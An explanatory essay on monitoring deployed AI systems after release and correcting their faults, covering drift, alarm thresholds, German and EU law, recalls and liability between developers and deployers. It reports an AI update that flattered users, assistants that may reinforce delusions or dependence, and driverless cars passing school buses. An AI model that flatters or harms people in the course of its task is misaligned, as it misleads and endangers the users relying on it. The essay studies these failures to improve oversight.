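Some systems distort the data later used to retrain them. If a hospital program predicts that a patient will die, and doctors then save the patient, the records show a patient with signs of danger who survived. A new version trained on those records will learn to underestimate those signs. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). One round of retraining lowered the specificity of a model that predicted deaths (the share of survivors it correctly left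 unflagged) by 9% to 39%.

Finally, the developer may change the system. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024). Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, though the later version did better on some other tasks. A business whose product always used the current version could have suddenly lost a working feature.

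An update can also hurt people without making an AI's answers less accurate. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites research on Replika, an AI companion app. After an unannounced update changed the companion's behavior, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold.

### Monitoring as a working process

Suppose the company with the mole program sells it to clinics where a dermatologist later examines every patient. At release, the program gave the wrong result for 2% of patients. The company first has to choose its indicators. The obvious one is the error rate against the dermatologist's diagnosis, broken down into missed cancers and false alarms, and by groups such as patients with dark skin. The company can add indicators that are available sooner, such as the share of moles the program flags, the brightness of the photographs,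 and how often doctors overrule the program.

A badly chosen indicator can be worse than none. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that the results of its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some of its testers had felt that something was wrong. The checks it used to decide on the release did not include a test for flattery, and users often approve of being flattered.

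The next step is to collect outcomes, which much of the monitoring depends on. The program has to store each result with the date and the software version, and the clinics have to send back the diagnoses so that the company can match them to the results.

The company then sets an alarm level. Suppose it wants to notice if the error rate rises from 2% to 3%. It will accept a false alarm in 5% of checks, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of cases it needs is about

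n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The company needs about 1,400 cases whose true outcome is known. Among that many patients, it would expect 28 errors if the error rate had not changed and 42 if it had risen to 3%. The alarm should go off at about 37 errors.

Larger changes take fewer cases to detect: about 390 for a rise from 2% to 4%, with the same reliability. Changes that affect only a small group are harder to detect. If patients with dark skin make up 5% of the total, the company has to follow about 28,000 patients to include 1,400 of them. A clinic that sees 200 patients a month would detect a rise to 3% among all its patients in seven months, but would need more than eleven years to detect the same rise among those with dark skin. A company that pools the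 results of 50 such clinics could do it in under three months. The developer may therefore be able to detect bias that appears after release even when none of its customers can.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A company that runs this test on a fresh batch every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. It could set a stricter threshold, though it would then miss more real rises, or it could use a chart that adds up small excesses from month to month. A false alarm takes up a few days of some engineers' time, whereas a missed rise may leave cancers untreated, so a company selling this program should accept many false alarms.

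When the alarm goes off, the company knows that errors have probably risen but not why. Investigators would sort the errors by clinic, camera, software version and type of patient. If most come from two clinics that bought new cameras in March, the cameras are probably the cause. If the errors are spread evenly and began on the day of an update, the cause is probably the update.

The plan should also specify who must act and when. For example, an engineer might have two days to check that the data are sound, after which a named manager must decide whether to warn the clinics. A doubling of missed cancers might trigger automatic suspension of the program. The company should settle these rules in advance, because if fixing a problem would be expensive, it will be tempted to wait for another month of data.

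### Outcomes that come late or never

The example makes monitoring look easier than it often is, because a dermatologist examines every patient. In many clinics, only the patients whom the program flags would see a dermatologist. The company would learn about false alarms within weeks, but a missed cancer might not be found for years, perhaps at a different hospital. A dermatologist could review a random sample of the photographs that the program had cleared, but if one in a thousand shows a missed cancer, a sample of 1,400 will probably contain only one or two.

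While a company waits for diagnoses, it can track the program's inputs and outputs. These signals are useful but don't measure errors. If a clinic starts seeing older patients, its photographs will change, but the program may still be accurate. Conversely, *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data* (Kore et al., 2024) found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the images. A company therefore needs to track performance as well as inputs and outputs, and it should check some outcomes by hand when changes in the inputs give an early warning.

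A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid a loan. Suppose its model refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants, and 4% of the other 800 fail to repay. A fault then makes the model refuse another 100 people who would have repaid as reliably as the rest. The default rate among the remaining 700 stays at 4%. The bank can see that it is refusing more people, but it cannot see that the new refusals are mistakes, because none of those people got a loan. If the model wrongly refuses mainly people from one group, the bank's repayment records will contain little sign of it.

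The most reliable way for a bank to find out whether its model wrongly refuses applicants is to approve a small random share of those it would refuse and see who repays. The bank loses money on those who default, and the defaulters may end up worse off too. It can sometimes learn more cheaply from credit records, which show how refused applicants managed loans from other lenders, though applicants who found another lender may not be typical of those refused. For decisions about bail or emergency calls, random approval or refusal would be unacceptable, and careful human review of a sample may be the best available check. A monitoring law that required only an error rate would not reveal wrongful refusals, because a lender could report a low rate for the people it accepted.

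### The German duty to observe products

German courts required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale long before companies sold AI. Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (1987) traces this duty to a 1940 judgment of the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court. A wholesaler had assembled taxis in Germany from parts imported from the United States. It had not been careless in selling them, because it could not at first have detected the design fault in their brakes. But complaints accumulated, and the court held the wholesaler liable for a later accident because, once it could recognise the danger, it had to do everything that could reasonably be expected to avert it.

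In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice made this a general duty, in a case about a fungicide to which the fungus had become resistant. Makers of mass-produced goods had to watch for still unknown harmful properties, find out what happened when people used the goods, and keep up with science and technology in their field. This was in effect a case of concept drift, because the fungus had changed while the chemical had not.

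The Honda decision of 9 December 1986 extended the duty to other companies' products. A motorcyclist had died after a Honda fitted with another firm's handlebar fairing became unstable at speed. The court held that a manufacturer must watch for dangerous combinations of its product with accessories that the product needs or has fittings for, and with accessories in common use. Schwenzer notes that a foreign manufacturer's sales company could also owe the duty if it was the manufacturer's only representative in Germany.

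In *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, a book on the duty in the digital age, Brenner (2025) thinks the last part of the Honda rule went too far. A manufacturer helps to create the danger if it recommends an accessory or builds a fitting for it, but not if its customers merely like the accessory. Brenner doubts that any general principle follows from holding the manufacturer responsible in the second case.

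A manufacturer may sell a product with a known danger that nobody can yet remove, provided that the benefits outweigh it. Brenner reasons that a company allowed to do this must keep looking for ways to reduce the danger after the sale. This reasoning extends to autonomous AI systems, because even a developer that trained one by the best available methods cannot predict everything it will do. If the system later develops harmful behaviour, the developer may not have been careless in releasing it, but is still responsible for noticing and responding. On this reasoning, opaque systems do not escape negligence law just because their errors are unforeseeable, and a developer must monitor a system more closely when its behaviour is harder to predict.

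Brenner also argues that the duty grows as monitoring technology improves. A manufacturer once had to read letters of complaint and the scientific literature. Now it should generally also search social media for reports of danger, analyse the sensor data its products already send back, and in suitable cases have them send more. Whether it must install extra sensors depends on the product. Companies already gather huge amounts of customer data for marketing, so Brenner sees little excuse for not also looking for safety problems.

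A manufacturer owes nothing further if its product was safe by the standards of its day and somebody later invents a safer one. Brenner puts new methods of breaking encryption in this category, which seems too lenient for software that can be updated at little cost. The duty also depends on how open the product is to other companies' software. A manufacturer that runs its own app store is fully responsible for how the apps and the device work together, but one that only provides a connection for other companies' software has the weaker duty from the Honda case. By the same logic, an AI developer that selects the tools its agent may use should watch them more closely than one whose customers connect their own.

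According to the legal guide The Legal 500, failing to monitor a product properly still counts as fault under German tort law. But the relevant provision protects interests such as life, health and property. If a model drifts and wrongly refuses someone a loan, the refusal harms none of these interests, so that person would have to rely on another law.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires monitoring even if no one has been injured, much as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had recommended for producers in general. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Some of the data will come from deployers, who have monitoring duties of their own. The provider uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including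 those on accuracy and bias. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems, a problem similar to the one in Honda.

The provider must describe all this in a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Act requires monitoring in proportion to the risk but prescribes no indicators, sample sizes or alarm levels. It originally required the Commission to adopt a detailed template for the plan by February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed issuing guidance instead, which would leave providers freer to decide what counts as enough monitoring.

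Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the system caused them only indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

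The stated aims are to detect risks early and ensure accountability, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But both articles concern high-risk systems, so the July 2026 amendments delayed them too. After those amendments, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, was still listing the incident guidance as a draft. Only providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already had a comparable duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

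Articles 72 and 73 depend on each other. The reporting deadline in Article 73 starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never looks for incidents could go years with nothing to report. Article 72 is supposed to prevent this by requiring providers to monitor their systems. Yet a rise in errors from 2% to 3% is not in itself a serious incident. Each additional missed cancer might be one if somebody traced it to the program, but a doctor who sees a single missed cancer will usually attribute it to the software's ordinary limits. Discrimination is even harder to spot because no single rejection reveals it. Detecting harms like these depends almost entirely on the monitoring plan, so a regulator that wants Article 73 to work should ask to see the plan's sample sizes.

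### A duty to know

Lange's paper, published in August 2026, makes a broader moral case for monitoring AI assistants that people use for months. It draws on the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who have power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that developers of such assistants are in the same position because they control how the assistant behaves, while users cannot check whether it serves them and come to rely on it as they confide in it and adapt it to their needs. Lange adds that developers undertake to act for their users by designing assistants that seem attentive and concerned and so invite trust. The argument needs this second step because power alone does not make someone a fiduciary. Employers, for example, have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries.

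A fiduciary must find out what it needs to know as part of its duty of care. Some harms build up so slowly that the user cannot see them, because each reply seems harmless. Over several weeks, an assistant that agrees with everything may strengthen the delusions of someone prone to them, or a lonely person may come to depend on it and let friendships lapse. Only the developer can compare thousands of conversations over time and see the pattern. Lange concludes that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't is already in breach, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. Negligence law doesn't go that far, because a claimant must show that the missing precaution would have made a difference.

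Developers can do at least some of this monitoring. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many people have these problems anyway. To find out whether it did, a developer would have to follow how users change over time, or release an update to a random half of them first and compare the two halves.

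The argument probably does not need the fiduciary label. Lawyers have disputed for years whether online companies can be fiduciaries, and Lange acknowledges the objection that the label could crowd out stronger regulation. Lange's proposals concern how developers organise themselves and do not give users a new right to sue. German product law and Article 72 already require companies to look for harm without treating them as fiduciaries. Lange does add a good reason to look for slow psychological harm, which a count of wrong answers would miss.

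Cost is a weaker objection to monitoring than it looks, at least for large developers, because checking 1,400 outcomes costs about the same whether a product has ten thousand users or ten million. A small company may have trouble paying for it, and Lange accepts that the duty extends only to reasonable inquiry. But a developer that says monitoring is too expensive would have to let outsiders examine its systems and cost estimates and publish their findings. This is a fair demand of a company with hundreds of millions of users, though it is a lot to ask of a start-up.

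Privacy is the more serious objection. Lange concedes that a developer can detect what users miss only by observing them more closely, which gives it more power over them. Brenner argues that data protection law does not prevent such monitoring because averting danger justifies the processing. This argument is convincing for the temperature of a battery but much less so for conversations about suicide, since European law gives health data special protection, and people who know that someone may be reading could stop asking for help.

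How accurate a detector must be depends on whether the developer uses it to act on individual users or only to count cases. Suppose 700 in a million users are losing touch with reality, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. Contacting all of them, or alerting someone else, would seriously intrude on thousands of healthy people. But the totals alone could be quite useful to staff for telling whether an update has made things worse, because the number of false alarms should stay roughly constant from month to month.

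A developer could also avoid learning about problems by designing its product so that it cannot detect them, and then cite its users' privacy. Lange would judge such a design by the developer's reasons for it. Choosing it to protect privacy limits what the duty requires, but choosing it to avoid finding out about problems breaches the duty. Lange adds that developers should document their decisions so that others can tell which reason applied. In practice, a company may well have both reasons and will write down the better one. A more workable test is whether the company could have learned what it needed by less intrusive means, such as regularly surveying volunteers or counting warning signs on users' own devices, both of which are possible even if it encrypts every conversation.

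## Correcting errors once they are found

Suppose the company with the mole program finds through monitoring that the program is missing more cancers than before, and traces the problem to a new camera. The finding protects patients only if someone acts on it. The company's options range from writing to its customers to destroying the model.

### The range of corrections

The mildest correction is for the company to warn doctors not to rely on a clear result from the new camera. A warning is cheap and quick, but it works only if busy doctors read and remember it. A more dependable correction is a restriction. The company could change the software so that it rejects photographs from the new camera, and doctors would have to examine those patients themselves.

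A patch changes part of the software, for instance by adjusting the colours of the new photographs before they reach the model. Retraining changes the model itself by running the training process again with photographs from the new camera added. If an update caused the fault, the company can roll back, or reinstall the previous version. This is often the fastest way to remove the fault completely, but it also brings back any faults that the update had fixed. Rolling back would not help here because the previous version has the same trouble with the new camera.

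If none of these works, the company can withdraw the system, but people who depend on it may suffer. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users were attached to. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

Deleting a model goes further, because the company can't bring it back. Regulators have ordered deletion when a company built a model from data it should not have used, or used the model harmfully. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, especially in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had to delete the photographs and the models built from them, and could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

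These corrections affect only future results. Some of the patients whom the mole program cleared last month still have cancer, and to help them the clinics must find every photograph from the new camera, check it again, and call patients back. Repairing past decisions is often the most expensive correction, and it is impossible if nobody kept the records. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 20,965 of the accusations (93%) were wrong. It later refunded about $21 million.

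### How quickly a developer must act

A legal duty to correct errors "promptly" means little unless the deadline depends on the harm. Suppose family doctors use the mole program on 10,000 patients a month, of whom 100 have cancer. The program used to miss ten of those cancers, and now it misses 20. Retraining and testing will take two months, so if the company does nothing in the meantime, the program will miss 20 more cancers than it would have before.

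If doctors working alone would miss 30 cancers a month, withdrawing the program immediately would make things worse. A better interim step is to send every patient photographed with the new camera to a dermatologist. This takes up some appointments, but it prevents most of the extra harm within days and gives the company time to test its repair properly.

A sensible rule would set a short deadline for limiting the harm and a longer one for the permanent repair. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this approach in its 2016 guidance on security flaws in medical devices. When a flaw poses an unacceptable risk to patients, the guidance asks the manufacturer to tell customers within 30 days of learning about it and to fix it within 60. Deadlines should also depend on the severity of the fault, since 30 days is far too long for one that could kill people every day, while one that misspells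 names can wait for the next scheduled update. The time should run from when the developer had good reason to suspect a fault, because otherwise the developer could gain time by investigating slowly.

OpenAI quickly withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases, even when the test figures looked good.

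OpenAI was able to restore the earlier model quickly because it still had that version and ran ChatGPT on servers it controlled, so users didn't have to install anything. But the rollback could not help users who had already acted on bad advice, for example by giving up a medicine.

### Why a fix needs its own test

Retraining changes many of a model's internal numbers at once, so it can cause errors in cases the model used to get right. Suppose the old mole program is wrong about 300 of 10,000 test patients, and the retrained one about only 200. The new version may have corrected 250 of the old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of those 150 patients have dark skin, the company has replaced one fault with another. The company can't see this from the overall error rates, so it has to run both versions on the same patients and examine the cases that went from right to wrong. It also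 has to test on new cases, because engineers can easily produce a fix that works only on the failures they already know about.

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, explains why some of the company's driverless taxis did not stay stopped. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

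The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. The formal recall came in December, but no car had to be brought in because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It thought its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

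The violations continued. The Robot Report noted that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus. On 9 November 2026 the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo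 Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The fix may well have removed the cause that Waymo's engineers found. But a human worker's mistake caused the January incident, which needed a different remedy, such as a second check on the worker's answer. A developer should judge a correction by whether the harmful behaviour has stopped, and that can take a lot of evidence to establish. If the cars had been passing one stopped bus in every 500, Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

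While it collected that evidence, Waymo could have kept its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. A wider suspension would have been harder to justify if Waymo is right that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because some passengers would have switched to cars driven by people.

Waymo did restrict driving in response to another fault. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, which it began installing on 16 June. Its cars were back on freeways by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and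 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

California banned the cars from its freeways two days later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents but was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The restriction is very effective because cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes. Deciding when to lift it is harder, and a regulator could reasonably demand as much evidence then as before a first release.

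### Changes approved in advance

When a regulator must approve a product, the approval process can slow down corrections. A manufacturer that retrains a medical AI model may need the FDA's permission for the new version, which can take months. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve planned changes along with the original device, based on a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits.

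The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, describes a plan for changing a device, which has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, including the data, the tests and the pass marks. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control those risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

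The mole company's plan might allow retraining for new cameras. Each new version would have to catch at least 90% of cancers in a set of photographs that the company never uses for training, and do no noticeably worse than the old version on any skin tone. A version that failed would not be released. The company could then update its product quickly but still test it properly, and it would have to choose the pass marks before it had a faulty product to fix. But a plan can cover only changes that somebody thought of in advance. An unexpected fault may still require a new application, and the company would have to rely on warnings and restrictions while it waited.

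The EU AI Act has a similar rule. A major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider specified those changes at the first assessment.

### Duties to warn and recall under American law

American courts have recognised a limited duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow, sets out the conditions. The seller must know, or have good reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. The people to warn must be identifiable and probably unaware of the risk. The seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

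These conditions are easier to meet for software than for, say, a lawnmower sold for cash 20 years ago. A developer usually has its customers' email addresses and can display a warning inside the program. It is less likely to know the people its customers use the program on, such as patients or job applicants. Warning the hospital may be enough to protect patients, but an employer that learns of a bias in its hiring tool has some reason not to tell applicants.

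The duty to recall in section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or after it volunteers to carry one out. The usual justification is that recalls are expensive and that agencies are better placed than juries to decide when one is worthwhile. If juries could demand recalls, manufacturers might have to take back old products every time they improved a design.

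This reasoning is less convincing when a company can repair every copy overnight by sending out an update. A court could still hold the company liable for selling a defective product. But if the system was reasonably safe when sold and became dangerous later, as with drift, the developer may have to issue a warning but not a repair, even if the repair would cost less. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and some states do not recognise even a duty to warn after sale. Legislatures can require repairs in particular industries, as Congress did for cars.

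### Correction under EU law

Article 20 of the EU AI Act sets a more general duty. A provider that believes, or has reason to believe, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions". It must make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. It must also inform deployers and distributors. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and tell the authorities. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

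The phrase "has reason to believe" prevents a provider from ignoring warning signs. But the duty depends on a breach of the Act rather than on harm, and providers largely choose their own accuracy levels. If the mole company declared an error rate of up to 5% in its instructions, it could argue that a rise from 2% to 3% required no correction. The article also does not mention repairing past decisions. The provider must act "immediately" but can choose which correction is appropriate, and a regulator would probably accept a restriction on the first day followed by a tested repair.

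A second EU law makes companies pay for damage caused by a missing or faulty correction. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and keeps its rule of strict liability for defective products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

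A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the product went on the market. The Directive removes this defence for software that remains within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If the mole company retrains its program and the new version misses more cancers, the company is liable for the resulting injuries even if it was careful. It is also liable if the product becomes unsafe because the company failed to supply a necessary update. Article 11 covers any update needed to maintain safety, so it should extend to problems like the new camera, although the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, discuss missing updates mainly for security flaws. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed much the same rule in 2019.

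The Directive makes a manufacturer liable if someone is hurt for lack of an update, unless the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner never installed it. It does not itself require manufacturers to provide updates. The duty to supply security updates comes from another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as Prighter's *Recital 31* explains.

A company might hesitate to correct a fault if doing so counted as admitting a defect. The Directive reduces this worry, because neither a recall nor an improved version is enough by itself to prove that the earlier product was defective. Federal courts in the United States have a similar rule, which stops claimants from using a later repair as evidence of negligence or a defect.

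The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty update cannot claim compensation under it.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it, so victims in a country that misses the deadline would have to use the older rules in the meantime or try to claim compensation from the state. Systems already on sale stay under the old law, probably unless they are substantially modified. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new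 one, including when the modification comes from an update or from the system's own learning, so a major retraining in 2027 could bring an older AI system under the new rules.

### Correction for the individual

Someone harmed by a wrong decision usually wants that decision changed, whether or not the system is fixed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some help. Article 16 gives people an enforceable right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, and Article 22 gives them an enforceable right to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human intervene. Recital 71, which is not binding, advises organisations that profile people to correct the causes of inaccurate personal data, minimise the risk of errors, and prevent discriminatory effects.

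The right to correct data under Colorado's SB 26-189 is similar. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks, for example, will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This works well if a bank has recorded someone's income as $6,000 instead of $60,000, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the model marks down because of their postcode, since the data is correct and the fault is in the model. A careful bank would also use the corrections to monitor its system. If 50 customers correct the same entry in a month, the bank should look for all other applications with the same mistake.

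Correcting a language model's output about one person is hard because the model has no entry for that person that anyone can edit. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it could only block the date, not correct it, and blocking it would also have hidden other information about the person. A filter can stop a false statement from reaching users, but it leaves the source of the error in the model.

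### Knowing how to retrain, and copies beyond recall

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2024, first released in 2023), Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues propose putting correction at the centre of AI law. They argue that liability should oblige firms to know what went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach of the law. For systems that developers keep updating, the paper would replace the EU's detailed rules for high-risk AI with a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful results "expeditiously". Developers could not use contracts to pass this duty on to their customers.

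The proposal is simple, and it would make companies keep the records needed for repairs. It would also give them a reason to pay for retraining when most of the benefit would go to other people. But like other rules that apply only after harm, the duty comes too late for the first victims. It would work better alongside duties to test and monitor than in place of them.

Kretschmer and colleagues accept that nobody can retrain a large model after every complaint, and expect developers and deployers to work together on faster fixes. Such fixes can be superficial. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues examined methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. With one leading method, further training on just ten unrelated examples brought most of the knowledge back. A developer that claims to have removed a capability should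 therefore test whether someone could easily restore it.

Most of these corrections work only if the developer can still change every copy of the system, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. The dataset's publisher took it down and released a cleaned version in August 2024. That month, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but other people had already copied the model and kept sharing it.

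The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a warning, release a better version and ask websites to remove the old one. Users who want a working product may well switch, and Kretschmer and colleagues point out that open-source communities have often fixed security flaws quickly. But anyone who wants the model because of its fault will keep the old copy. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result. Kretschmer and colleagues would also place liability first on the deployer that adapts an open model. Liability gives a hospital or bank good reason to replace a faulty version, but it has little effect on an anonymous user with harmful aims.

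## Dividing the duties between developers and deployers

Most AI products pass through several companies before they affect anyone, so a duty to test, monitor or correct has to specify which company owes it. Suppose a software company sells hospitals a triage tool that reads a nurse's notes on each patient arriving at the emergency department and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The tool runs on a general language model that the software company rents from another firm. It sometimes rates a woman having a heart attack as non-urgent because her notes mention nausea and tiredness but not chest pain.

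| | What it can test | Which failures it sees | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's general medical knowledge | Only those its customers report | The model itself, though a change affects every other customer |
| Tool company | The finished tool, on past notes from several hospitals | Only those that hospitals report | The tool's instructions, fixed safety rules and choice of model |
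| Hospital | The tool, on its own past patients | Most of them, because it learns who had a heart attack | Its own use of the tool, which it can restrict or stop |
| Nurse | Very little in advance | One patient at a time | A single rating |

The model developer can change the model but sees hardly any of its failures. The hospital sees the most failures and cannot change the model, so any workable division of duties has to make the hospital pass on what it learns. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) points out that who should handle the risks also depends on how the developer releases its model. If the developer rents out the model, it can update it overnight, and the tool company then has to test its product again. If the tool company downloads the model's weights instead, nobody can update its copy without its knowledge, but it has to repair the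 model's faults itself.

### The cheapest precaution

Economists who study law usually place a duty on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose the tool company could prevent most of the heart-attack errors by spending £200,000 on better tests and a fixed rule for these symptoms. Its 100 hospitals could instead each pay £60,000 a year, or £6 million in total, for a second nurse to recheck the notes. The duty should then fall on the tool company.

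The answer can differ for another fault in the same tool. If one hospital's nurses use a local abbreviation that the tool misreads, the hospital could discover this for perhaps £5,000 by running the tool on a few hundred old records. To find the same fault, the tool company would have to study the habits of all 100 hospitals. It therefore makes more sense to assign each precaution to whoever can take it most cheaply than to assign them all to one company.

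The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies applied similar reasoning to cars. The owner of an ordinary car decides when, where and how to drive it, and whether to have it repaired. The owner of a self-driving car still decides when and where to go, but the producer's software sets the route and speed, and the producer handles maintenance. The producer may therefore be a much better party to hold liable than the owner.

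Finding 11 of the Group's report turns this into a rule for technologies with two operators. The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, such as the car's owner. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support, such as map data and software updates. Strict liability should fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk. The Group chose control as the test because the benefit to each operator is often hard to measure. It also wanted legislatures to name the liable operator in advance, for example the company that enters a self-driving car in the national register.

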